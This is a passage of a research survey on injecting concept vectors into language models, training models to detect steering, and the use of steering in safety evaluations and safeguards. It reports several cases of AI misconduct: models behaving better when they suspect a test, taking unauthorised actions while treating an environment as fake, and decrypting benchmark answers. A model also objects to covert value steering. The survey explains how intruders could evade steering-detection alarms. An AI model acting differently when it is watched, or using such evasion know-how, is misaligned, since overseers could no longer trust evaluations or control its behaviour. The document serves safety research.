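The second condition matters if the question is whether models have something like human self-awareness. It matters less for whether a model can reliably report an intervention, since even the simple rule could do that. For reliable reporting, failing to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt is the more serious problem, because it causes false alarms whenever the input is unusual enough.

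Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the two-way task can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it. They think researchers could probably train models to tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. They left out models with such training because it might create a mechanism for that one task, and they wanted to know what models could do without the training.

### Which models outsiders can test

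Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, surveys a year of research on concept injection. Shiller also reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how far explanations other than introspection could account for the results. The survey covers how models' learned denials of mental states relate to the accuracy of their answers.

Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Shiller also thinks we should not assume that current training produces introspection by default. Without that assumption, these other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection but don't settle the question.

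The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models, and researchers outside the companies can't inject vectors into them. Singh and colleagues used open-weight models because they couldn't do this with the Claude models that Lindsey had tested. Shiller argues that, since simpler explanations account for much of what is seen in open-weight models, researchers with access to closed models now have to show that their own models are different.

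This seems a fair way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that closed models would fail. Hahami and colleagues note in their follow-up that the bias they found in a small model may not occur in much larger ones. A company could easily check this by repeating Lindsey's control with logits instead of answers. It could then run the three-way task on the same model, using an injection and a prompt that the model detects equally often when asked only whether anything is unusual.

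## Models trained to detect steering

Maunsell's monkeys practised for thousands of trials and earned juice for correct answers, whereas almost none of the models described so far had any practice. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to detect injections. The trained models are much more reliable at this than untrained ones, but in the only study that checked, they also became easier to steer.

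### What the models practised on

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering. They made concept vectors much as Lindsey had, subtracting the average activations for 152 everyday things, such as tables and bread, from each concept's activations. They injected each vector about two-thirds of the way through the network, and only at the last token of the prompt.

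The training covered 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16. In half of the chat examples about injections, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. An eighth contained random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and an eighth contained no injection. In both of these cases, the correct answer was that there was no injected thought. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

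They left the original weights W unchanged and trained an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that adds a correction ΔW to W. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including abstract nouns, verbs, kinds of computer code and words in 13 languages.

| Model | Reported an injection, before training | Reported an injection, after training | Named the concept, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
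| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models made a false alarm in this test, but with 125 control trials, the true rate could still be about 2%. In a separate test of where in the prompt the injection occurred, Gemma made false alarms on 4% to 6% of control trials. Hit rates also vary between tests. In a comparison of layers, Llama 3 8B detected 88% of injections at the depth used in the main test, twice its rate in the main test itself.

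Detection rose steeply with strength. Gemma detected almost nothing at strength 0.5, 56% of injections at 1 and 94% at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted a steep rise from a standard result about detecting a known signal in noise. The best possible detector has a sensitivity of

d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes how much activations ordinarily vary from prompt to prompt, in each direction. An injection is easy to detect if it moves the activations in a direction in which they normally vary little. In the simplest case, where v has length 1 and the activations vary along it independently with standard deviation σ, the formula becomes d′ = α/σ. If σ is 0.5 and the detector makes 1% false alarms, it catches 9% of injections at strength 0.5, 37% at strength 1 and 95% at strength 2. But almost any detector with a fixed cut-off would give a curve of this shape, so the steep rise is weak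 evidence that the models approximate the best one.

### Which vectors the training covers

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma on concept vectors computed by several other methods and scaled to the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of injections when the cosine similarity to the original kind of vector was about 0.8 or more, and 64% when it was 0.70. With three methods that gave similarities below 0.3, it detected 1% to 9%, and it detected no random directions.

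This supports the prediction that transfer depends on how similar the new vector is to the training vectors. None of the methods gave a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so we don't know where in that range detection fails.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect particular directions rather than unusual activity in general. Their training encouraged this by rewarding the model for answering "no" to random noise. Maunsell's monkeys never had to ignore one kind of current and report another. A model trained to report noise too might have become a more general detector.

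The prompt could also make a trained model miss an injection. When the text before the question was about a different concept from the injected one, correct responses fell to 70%, and the errors were failures to report anything. The researchers tested such text only with an injection, so the results don't show whether a prompt that strongly suggests a concept would cause false alarms, as 20 sentences about sushi did in the untrained models.

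### Turning many concepts into one signal

The trained models detected concepts they weren't trained on, even though vectors for different concepts point in different directions. To find out how, Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran Gemma with and without an injection and took the difference in activations between the two runs at each later layer, which shows what remains of the injection there. They averaged the last-layer differences over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction.

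For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the injection's effect and the detection direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. No single layer was responsible, and removing the most important attention heads at any one layer barely changed detection.

A single formula predicted most of this change:

Δ = Av + b

Here v is the injected vector, Δ is its effect at the last layer, and A and b are a matrix and a vector that stay the same for every concept. On 28 new concepts, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of 0.85. A formula that could only stretch v, without rotating it, reached 0.44. When the researchers added the predicted effect directly at the last layer, the probability of a detection response was 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a normal injection. Adding the original vector at the last layer gave 0.326,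 no higher than with no injection. So the layers in between turn a vector for "anger" or "love" into something that the output stage converts into "yes".

The starting similarity of 0.2 is small but far larger than the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space of this size, possibly because every concept vector came from subtracting the same average for everyday objects, so all the vectors share a component. The detector may rely partly on that component, which would make its success with new concepts less impressive.

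### Easier to steer after training

Cicmil and Krug asked whether a monkey that had learned to detect current in MT would correct for it when judging motion. Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran a rough equivalent with 150 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, made a vector for the wrong answer, and counted how often steering produced that answer. They made separate vectors of the same length for the trained and untrained versions of each model, so that changes to the model's representations would not give either version an advantage.

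| Model | Gave the targeted wrong answer, before training | Gave the targeted wrong answer, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models gave the wrong answer more often after training. These figures are averages over strengths from 4 to 32, well above the strength at which Gemma detected most injections.

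Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. The first is that detection and ordinary answering use different pathways, so the "yes" signal never feeds back to oppose the vector. The toy model predicted this, but separate pathways would leave the bias unchanged instead of increasing it. The second is that training damaged the representations the models use to recall facts, which would leave less to counteract the vector. The differences between models fit the second explanation better. Gemma had both the largest increase in bias and the worst losses on general tests. The increase did not track detection ability, since Qwen 2.5 7B became a good detector with an increase of about 4 points, while DeepSeek detected only half of the injections and had an increase of almost 13.

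The scoring may also account for some of the increase, because it counts an incoherent answer as a failure of steering. At strength 32, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent, perhaps because it had been trained to write clear replies to prompts with strong injections. Suppose the untrained model gives incoherent answers 55% of the time and the targeted wrong answer 20% of the time, while the trained model is always coherent and gives the targeted answer 44% of the time. The success rate has more than doubled, but 44% of the *coherent* answers are the targeted one in both cases. Comparing the models only at strengths where both write coherently would avoid this problem.

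A second test used 100 harmful requests and a vector that pushes a model to comply. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of the requests before training and 23% after it. The rates were 2% and 34% at strength 4, and 19% and 55% at strength 32. The trained model was clearly less safe, and steering still affected it even though it had learned to detect steering, with the weakest strength raising its compliance by 11 points. But much of the gap between the untrained and trained models existed before any steering. On the scale used for d′, strength 32 moved the untrained model by about 1.4 standard deviations and the trained one by about 0.9. The test therefore shows that training weakened the model's refusals, but it doesn't show that training made steering more effective.

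There is good evidence that learning to detect steering gave the models no reliable protection, and weaker evidence that it made them more susceptible. This favours the outcome in which a monkey learns to report the current but its judgements stay biased. The match isn't exact, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not ask the models about an injection while they answered the factual questions, so we can't be sure they detected those vectors. The training also never rewarded the models for resisting the steering, whereas the monkey that saw white dots was rewarded for discounting the added signal and still failed to.

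In a 2026 post about *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa write that they do not expect the gap to persist in a sufficiently advanced model, but they give no evidence for this. They also report that they found it difficult to train models to reject steering. They struggled to keep the models fluent, and because the vector affects what a model writes during training, the model can learn the steered behaviour along with the intended behaviour.

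### Locating injections and naming them

Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models on their task of finding the injected sentence among ten. Averaged over layers and injection strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new concepts rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Accuracy rose less in the larger models, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion.

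The smallest model reached only 28.2% when the researchers always injected at the same layer during training, and 14.9% when they injected random noise instead of concepts. So training at one layer carried over only partly to others, as training at one site in V1 did for monkeys.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to a task the model had not been trained on, judging which of two injections was stronger. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing. At the best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%.

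Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained two adapters for Gemma 3 27B. One learned only to report whether there was an injection, and the other also learned to name the injected concept. Some prompts asked for arbitrary answers, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, which made a preference for "yes" less useful. On 50 new nouns, both versions detected every injection and made no false alarms, although the injections were weak and stopped before the reply began. Before training, the model reported 37.2% of injections and made false alarms on 75.4% of control trials.

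The version trained to name concepts named 84.6% of them correctly. The version trained only on detection detected every injection but named only 2.6% of the concepts correctly, up from none before training. This separates detection from identification more clearly than any result from untrained models.

Thompson and colleagues then tested whether training improved other kinds of self-monitoring. They asked the model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a concept, and measured how much the instruction changed the concept's presence in the activations. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference. They also injected a concept and, without letting the model name it, asked for its opposite, where one might find it, or whether it was alive. Both the untrained model and the one trained on detection called everything "living", including concrete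 and spears. Each question was tested with only six concepts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

They conclude that the ability to report injections may have little to do with modeling one's own mental states. This is a reasonable conclusion about the models they trained, but their results are weaker evidence about untrained models, which may detect injections in another way.

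### Learning from examples in the prompt

Models can also learn to report injections without any change to their weights. Researchers gave five open-weight models conversations in which each user message carried an injection and each reply gave the correct label for it. The last message carried an injection of a new concept, and the model had to supply the label. With enough examples, all five models did better than chance at saying whether the injection was at an early, middle or late layer. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B were nearly perfect at this task and at labelling the injection's strength as low, medium or high. They also gave sensible labels to strengths that had not appeared in the examples.

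A model could do this without recognising the injection as an intervention. If stronger injections disrupt its processing more, it only has to learn to associate greater disruption with the label "high".

One experiment tested whether models could recognise an injected emotion without naming it. Each model had to add two numbers, but double the result whenever it sensed a particular emotion, such as anger. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B did this best. In a harder task, the model had to summarise a numbered amendment to the US Constitution, or the next amendment if it sensed the emotion. Only Gemma-4-31B clearly succeeded on average, and it had some success when given the instruction without examples. It did well with anger, joy, sadness and love but poorly with fear and disgust.

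An injection can therefore change how a model carries out an unrelated task, if the model has instructions about what to do. None of these tasks tested whether the model could also cancel the injection's own effect on its answers. The distractors were other injected concepts, so the results don't show whether ordinary angry text would have triggered the same response.

### An existing signal or a new detector

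An injection leaves a trace in the model's later layers, and training can teach the model to use that trace to report the injection, even if it didn't use the trace before. A high score after training therefore doesn't show that the model could already detect injections.

Other evidence suggests that some models had a usable signal of steering before they were trained to detect it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found such a signal in the later layers of a Qwen model that almost always answered "no", and the experiments with examples in the prompt did not change the weights. The models also learned quickly. During Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training, detection of new concepts rose from 0% to about 70% in the first of four passes through the data, and Thompson and colleagues' detection adapters stopped improving before the end of a single pass.

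Fast learning can also come from a shortcut. Thompson and colleagues' smaller adapters reached high accuracy too, but they were generally more likely to make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions when a vector was present. The researchers chose a larger adapter because it caused the fewest of these false "yes" answers.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that training redirects a computation the model already performs. In the untrained Gemma 2 9B, a formula of the same kind predicted an injection's effect at the last layer almost as accurately as after training. But adding the untrained model's predicted effect to the trained model did not trigger detection. A network may carry many disturbances forward in a regular way whether or not it detects them, so this regularity alone is weak evidence that the model had a detector before training. The paper's results are consistent with training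 having attached a new readout to existing processing.

Thompson and colleagues trained the same model in which other researchers had found gate features and evidence carriers. Resetting those features in the trained version would show whether it still relies on the old circuit.

### The cost to ordinary abilities

Ni and Maunsell's monkeys got worse at seeing faint stimuli in the part of the visual field where they had learned to detect a current. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models trained to detect steering also lost performance, with the largest loss in Gemma 2 9B. They then scaled the adapter down, using W + sΔW with s between 0 and 1, and measured detection along with scores on two general tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

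| Share of the adapter (s) | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 (fully trained) | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

The trade-off resembles the one in monkeys, but the cause may be different. School mathematics has little to do with injected concepts, so this looks more like general damage from training on short, repetitive replies than two signals competing for the same circuit. An adapter trained on the same replies without injections would help to distinguish these explanations. A closer equivalent of the monkeys' loss would be a decline in the model's ability to recognise the practised concepts in ordinary text, which none of these studies measured.

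Training doesn't always cause such severe damage. The MMLU score of Hahami and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fell from 69.6% to only 67.7% after training with concepts injected at varying layers, and to 61.8% when the layer was always the same. Neither version did worse on a test of everyday reasoning. Thompson and colleagues compared their models on just 35 general questions, too few to reveal a modest decline.

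## What follows for safety tools that use steering

Anthropic has used steering to reduce its models' suspicion that they are in a test, to limit the help they give certain users, and to check what their internal features do. How much it matters whether the model notices the steering differs in each case. Even a suspicion of being steered could spoil an evaluation, but a safeguard that users know about might work just as well if the model recognised it too.

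### Hiding the test from the model

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may mention it, or researchers may find signs of it only in the activations. Anthropic looked for both in automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview, according to its April 2026 system card. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, it found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In transcripts of real internal coding work, it found awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. The model's behavior in audits may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in real work.

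To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic made three steering vectors from pairs of prompts. The pairs contrasted agents that did and did not recognise a test, monitored and unmonitored outputs, and agents behaving differently when observed and unobserved. Anthropic then suppressed these vectors in an earlier version of the model and ran its behavioural tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of the card, adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

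The lack of change in deception is harder to interpret than the rise in misuse. Perhaps the model is equally honest whether or not it suspects a test. But the steering may also have failed to remove the suspicion, or it may have removed one reason for suspicion and added another by making the model's processing unusual. Results from Opus 4.6 suggest that failure to remove suspicion is a serious possibility. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering reduced the model's mentions of being in a test but often had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

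The rise in misuse is also ambiguous. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic suggested that its tests might underestimate how readily the model helps with misuse outside testing. It also suggested that wondering whether it is being tested might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case real requests would trigger the same caution. The steering would then have removed a useful defence along with the suspicion. This could mislead an evaluator even if the model did not notice the steering.

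If the model does notice something unusual, it may conclude that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used one environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

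These figures give a sense of how much suspicion could distort a result. Suppose that steering makes Fable 5.2 suspicious in one run out of five, and that it then behaves as it did when told about the benchmark. The evaluator would measure a cheating rate of

0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 7% = 28.6%

instead of 34%. If half the runs were suspicious, the measured rate would be 20.5%. A vague sense that something is off may have less effect than an explicit statement, but the model doesn't need to identify steering for the error to arise.

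A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, so evaluators can't assume that its true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports cases, found by analysing activations, in which the model treated an environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. The activations came from an early snapshot, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes another way that recognising a test can distort its results. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but in some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers instead.

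A model that recognised steering would have an especially clear sign that it was being tested, since ordinary users of Claude cannot inject vectors. It might even have learned what steering implies from its training data. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, after Anthropic had described using steering to suppress evaluation awareness in at least two system cards. As Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue, a model that can detect steering could make its behaviour depend on whether it is being steered. The open-weight models that confused injections with manipulated prompts give little reason to expect this yet, but the system cards that rely on steering cover different models.

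The problem Anthropic was trying to measure has grown. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A high score means that the internal readings link the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

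Steering could help provide that estimate, but only if researchers can show that it removes the suspicion without creating more. The white-box section of the Mythos 5.1 card, which covers the model's internals, relies on reading activations and reports no steering. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

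### Steering a model in use

Developers can also use steering to limit a deployed model's behavior. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite earlier work that used it to reduce flattery and promote honesty. The steering vector might stay active through a whole conversation, so the model would have many more chances to notice it than in a short test.

A real product nearly used steering covertly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier AI models without telling users. Data Science Dojo's *claude fable 5* lists the intended methods as prompt changes, steering vectors or fine-tuning, and cites Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, after heavy criticism. Users who trigger the safeguard now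 get a visible switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated two days after the release, calls the withdrawn version the initial one.

The covert version would have worked best if Fable 5 had noticed nothing, but Fable 5 would then have given the user worse code and might sincerely have called it its best effort. In Lindsey's experiments with prefilled words, an injection made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept as its own a word it had not chosen, which shows how this could happen. Steering for honesty or a steady character raises a similar concern. A vector that usually reduces flattery might make a model needlessly harsh towards someone in distress, and a model unaware of the vector could not warn anyone that the vector was the cause.

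A model that detected something unusual might become cautious or start commenting on itself during ordinary work. It might also misidentify the cause. Models are poor at distinguishing injections from strange text, so a coding assistant could conclude that a user's file contained malicious instructions and refuse to continue. To the developer, this would look like an unrelated failure.

If the model recognised the steering, it could reveal a secret safeguard to the user. Detection would do much less harm to a safeguard that had already been disclosed. The model might still try to work around the steering, although training models to detect steering has not made them resist it.

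Recognizing steering could also matter to the model itself, if it has morally relevant preferences. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5.1 accepted monitoring and further training but objected to having its values covertly steered. This is weak evidence about its welfare, because Anthropic is unsure whether the model has morally relevant interests, and Mythos 5.1 itself often notes that training may have shaped its reports.

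Models sometimes seem to recover partway through an answer, as when Opus 4.1 mentioned amphitheatres and then remarked that this was odd. The original question remains in the context while the model writes, so the model can return to it even if nothing in the model has detected the vector. A developer who checks only the first sentence could overestimate how well steering will control the model's behaviour over a long reply, while scoring only the final answer could miss a harmful suggestion that the model later withdrew.

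### Checking what a feature does

A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, so researchers need another way to check whether the model uses the feature as the label suggests. They can strengthen or weaken the feature by steering and see what happens. Anthropic did this with a feature in Mythos Preview that it had labelled "unsafe and risky code", using a transcript in which the model was searching a computer's process files for login credentials.

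When researchers weakened the feature, the model stopped considering the search and pursued its task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it moderately, the model called the task unsafe and refused, which also reduced the searching. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misconduct, and higher strengths led to refusals. In Anthropic's explanation, the feature represents both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it, so a small increase makes the action more salient and a larger one makes the judgement strong enough to stop it.

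As supporting evidence, Anthropic compared the feature with vectors for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine similarity of 0.13, which is weak but well above what two random directions in a large model would normally have.

The model may instead have refused because its processing had become strange. Strengthening and weakening had different effects, which is some evidence against this explanation. Adding a vector disturbs the activations as much as subtracting it, so if any disturbance of that size caused refusals, both should have done so. However, a detector that responds to only one direction could still produce the difference, as the toy model's would.

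A second example tests a description instead of a single feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of the line suggested that it was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme.

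To check this, the researchers rewrote the description so that it was about a mouse, with "house" in place of "habit" and cheese in place of carrots. They converted both versions into activations, took the difference Δ, and steered the model at that one token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖

The double bars denote length, so α gives the size of the injection as a fraction of the original activation. When the injection was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, including one with a bracketed note about intending a slightly humorous context.

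The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be altered when the words are converted into an activation. The odd note could also be a reaction to two conflicting plans. If the conversion was poor, the description could be right even when the steering failed. But if the model was reacting to a conflict, an unusual ending would be little evidence of what the original activation represented.

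This kind of experiment would be even harder to interpret if the model knew that a researcher was testing a feature, because it might comment on the intervention or guess the expected response. The result could mislead even if the model noticed nothing, because an injection can produce the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use.

### What to check before trusting a steered result

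**Detection at the strength used.** Detection rises steeply with strength, so a detection rate from a different strength is of little use. Strengths from different papers are also hard to compare. Fonseca Rivera and Africa multiplied vectors of whatever length their method produced, whereas *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which steers six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, first scales its vector to the average length of the activations. A comparable figure is

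relative strength = α‖v‖/‖h‖

If the steering vector v has length 20 and a typical activation has length 100, a strength of 4 adds a vector 0.8 times as long as the activation. If v is as long as the activation, the same strength adds a vector 4 times as long as the activation, which makes the intervention five times as strong.

The test should also use the same vector, layer and tokens as the evaluation, because models detect some directions much better than others. A model that fails to detect a vector for "bread" might detect one for "nobody is testing me". Asking the model to choose which of two passages contains the injection would reduce the effect of learned denials and of a general bias towards answering yes.

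Researchers can measure how much of a steering effect comes from simply disturbing the model by steering with a random vector of the same length as the feature's vector. For example, a model might refuse 10% of requests without steering and 30% when researchers strengthen an "unsafe code" feature. If random vectors raise refusals to 28%, the feature's content explains very little of the increase.

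However, random vectors can make steering look less noticeable than it is, because models usually detect them far less often than concept vectors. Researchers also need meaningful vectors about unrelated subjects, ideally ones that the model detects as often as the vector they are testing. If an unrelated vector changes the behaviour just as much, the change may come from the model noticing something rather than from the content of the steering. Reversing the vector is another useful comparison, as in the experiment on unsafe code.

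Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic reduced the signs of evaluation awareness in the activations, so evaluators could use the prompt to lower suspicion without steering. If a more realistic prompt and a steering vector both increase cooperation with misuse, the evaluator has better grounds for attributing the increase to reduced suspicion. If only the vector does, the vector may be damaging the model's ability to recognise misuse. Researchers could also add a line such as peralice's to the prompt to see whether the model behaves better when it expects a test.

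Measuring detection also requires prompt controls, because the surrounding text can make a model miss an injection. Evaluations that use steering involve long and sometimes strange text, so a detection rate measured with a short, neutral prompt may not apply to them.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model almost always denied an injection even though its later layers showed strong signs of it. A steered model that never mentions being tested may likewise still represent that it is being tested, so evaluators have reason to check internal signals as well as answers.

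The reading must not depend on the direction the researchers changed. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, scores evaluation awareness as p·h, where h is the activation vector and p has length 1. Subtracting 3p from h lowers the score at that layer by exactly 3, whatever the rest of the model computes. The drop confirms that the researchers subtracted the vector, but not that this removed the model's evaluation awareness. To test that, they could read a later layer with a probe built from different data, or use a method other than a probe.

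Other methods also make errors, so agreement between methods is more convincing than a clear result from one. In Mythos Preview, the probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions of activations. Those descriptions usually get the theme right but can contain invented details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in a text about his dynasty. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can sometimes alter their activations on instruction, so even an accurate tool for reading activations may sometimes miss what it is meant to detect.

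**The same tests are worth repeating after each round of training.** Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later training of Mythos Preview, so a vector that suppressed suspicion in one version might do something else in the next. The ability to detect injections can change too. In OLMo, it emerged during preference training that never mentioned injections. Anthropic steered against evaluation awareness on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so the result is less direct evidence about the released model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks apart, yet they differed sharply in peralice's test, if that result holds up.

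### Detection as an alarm against tampering

A model that detects steering could in principle alert people to tampering. For example, an intruder who controlled the computers running a model could add a vector that made it comply with harmful requests, and the model might report the change. But most conversations would be unaltered, so even rare false alarms could greatly outnumber real ones.

Opus 4.1 has a hit rate of about 20%. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. If someone altered 100 of 10,000 conversations, the model would report about 20 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would also raise 297 alarms in the other 9,900 conversations. Only 20 of the 317 alarms, or about 6%, would be real.

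With h as the hit rate, f as the false-alarm rate and p as the share of conversations that someone has altered, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The table applies it to several cases. The 95.5% hit rate comes from the best model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, and the 2.4% false-alarm rate is the highest compatible with that model's 125 clean control trials. The lowest share of altered conversations, 0.03%, is Anthropic's estimate of the traffic that Fable 5's original safeguard would affect. It shows how rare a deliberate intervention can be, although that safeguard wasn't tampering.

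| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Conversations altered | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 50% |
| 95.5% | 2.4% | 1% | 29% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 95.5% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 1.2% |

The true false-alarm rates may be much lower than the limits used here, but 100 trials are too few to show this. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, researchers would need about 1,500 control trials without a false alarm. Those trials should include the odd requests and conflicting instructions that appear in real conversations, because a model that mistakes unusual text for an injection will raise more false alarms on them than on clean test prompts.

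Alarms become more useful if the intruder steers every conversation. In 1,000 conversations, an operator would expect about 30 false alarms from an untouched model and about 200 alarms from a steered one. The operator couldn't trust any single alarm, but the increase would be unmistakable. If the intruder steered only 1% of conversations, the expected number of alarms would rise from 30 to just under 32. The operator would then need roughly 40,000 conversations for the increase to reach two standard deviations, even if they knew the normal alarm rate exactly.

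These calculations also assume that the intruder doesn't try to avoid detection. A trained model can miss vectors that differ greatly from those in its training, so an intruder could look for a harmful vector among them. The intruder could also add a second vector that makes the model less likely to say yes. Reading an internal signal instead of the model's answer would make that harder, but the operator would have to measure the signal's false alarms separately.

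An operator with a trusted copy of the model can more simply run the same text through both copies and compare the activations, which should match closely if nobody has intervened. This would reveal steering in any direction without asking the model anything. A customer who sees only the replies cannot make that comparison, and any warning from the model would have to reach them through the same output that the intruder is steering.
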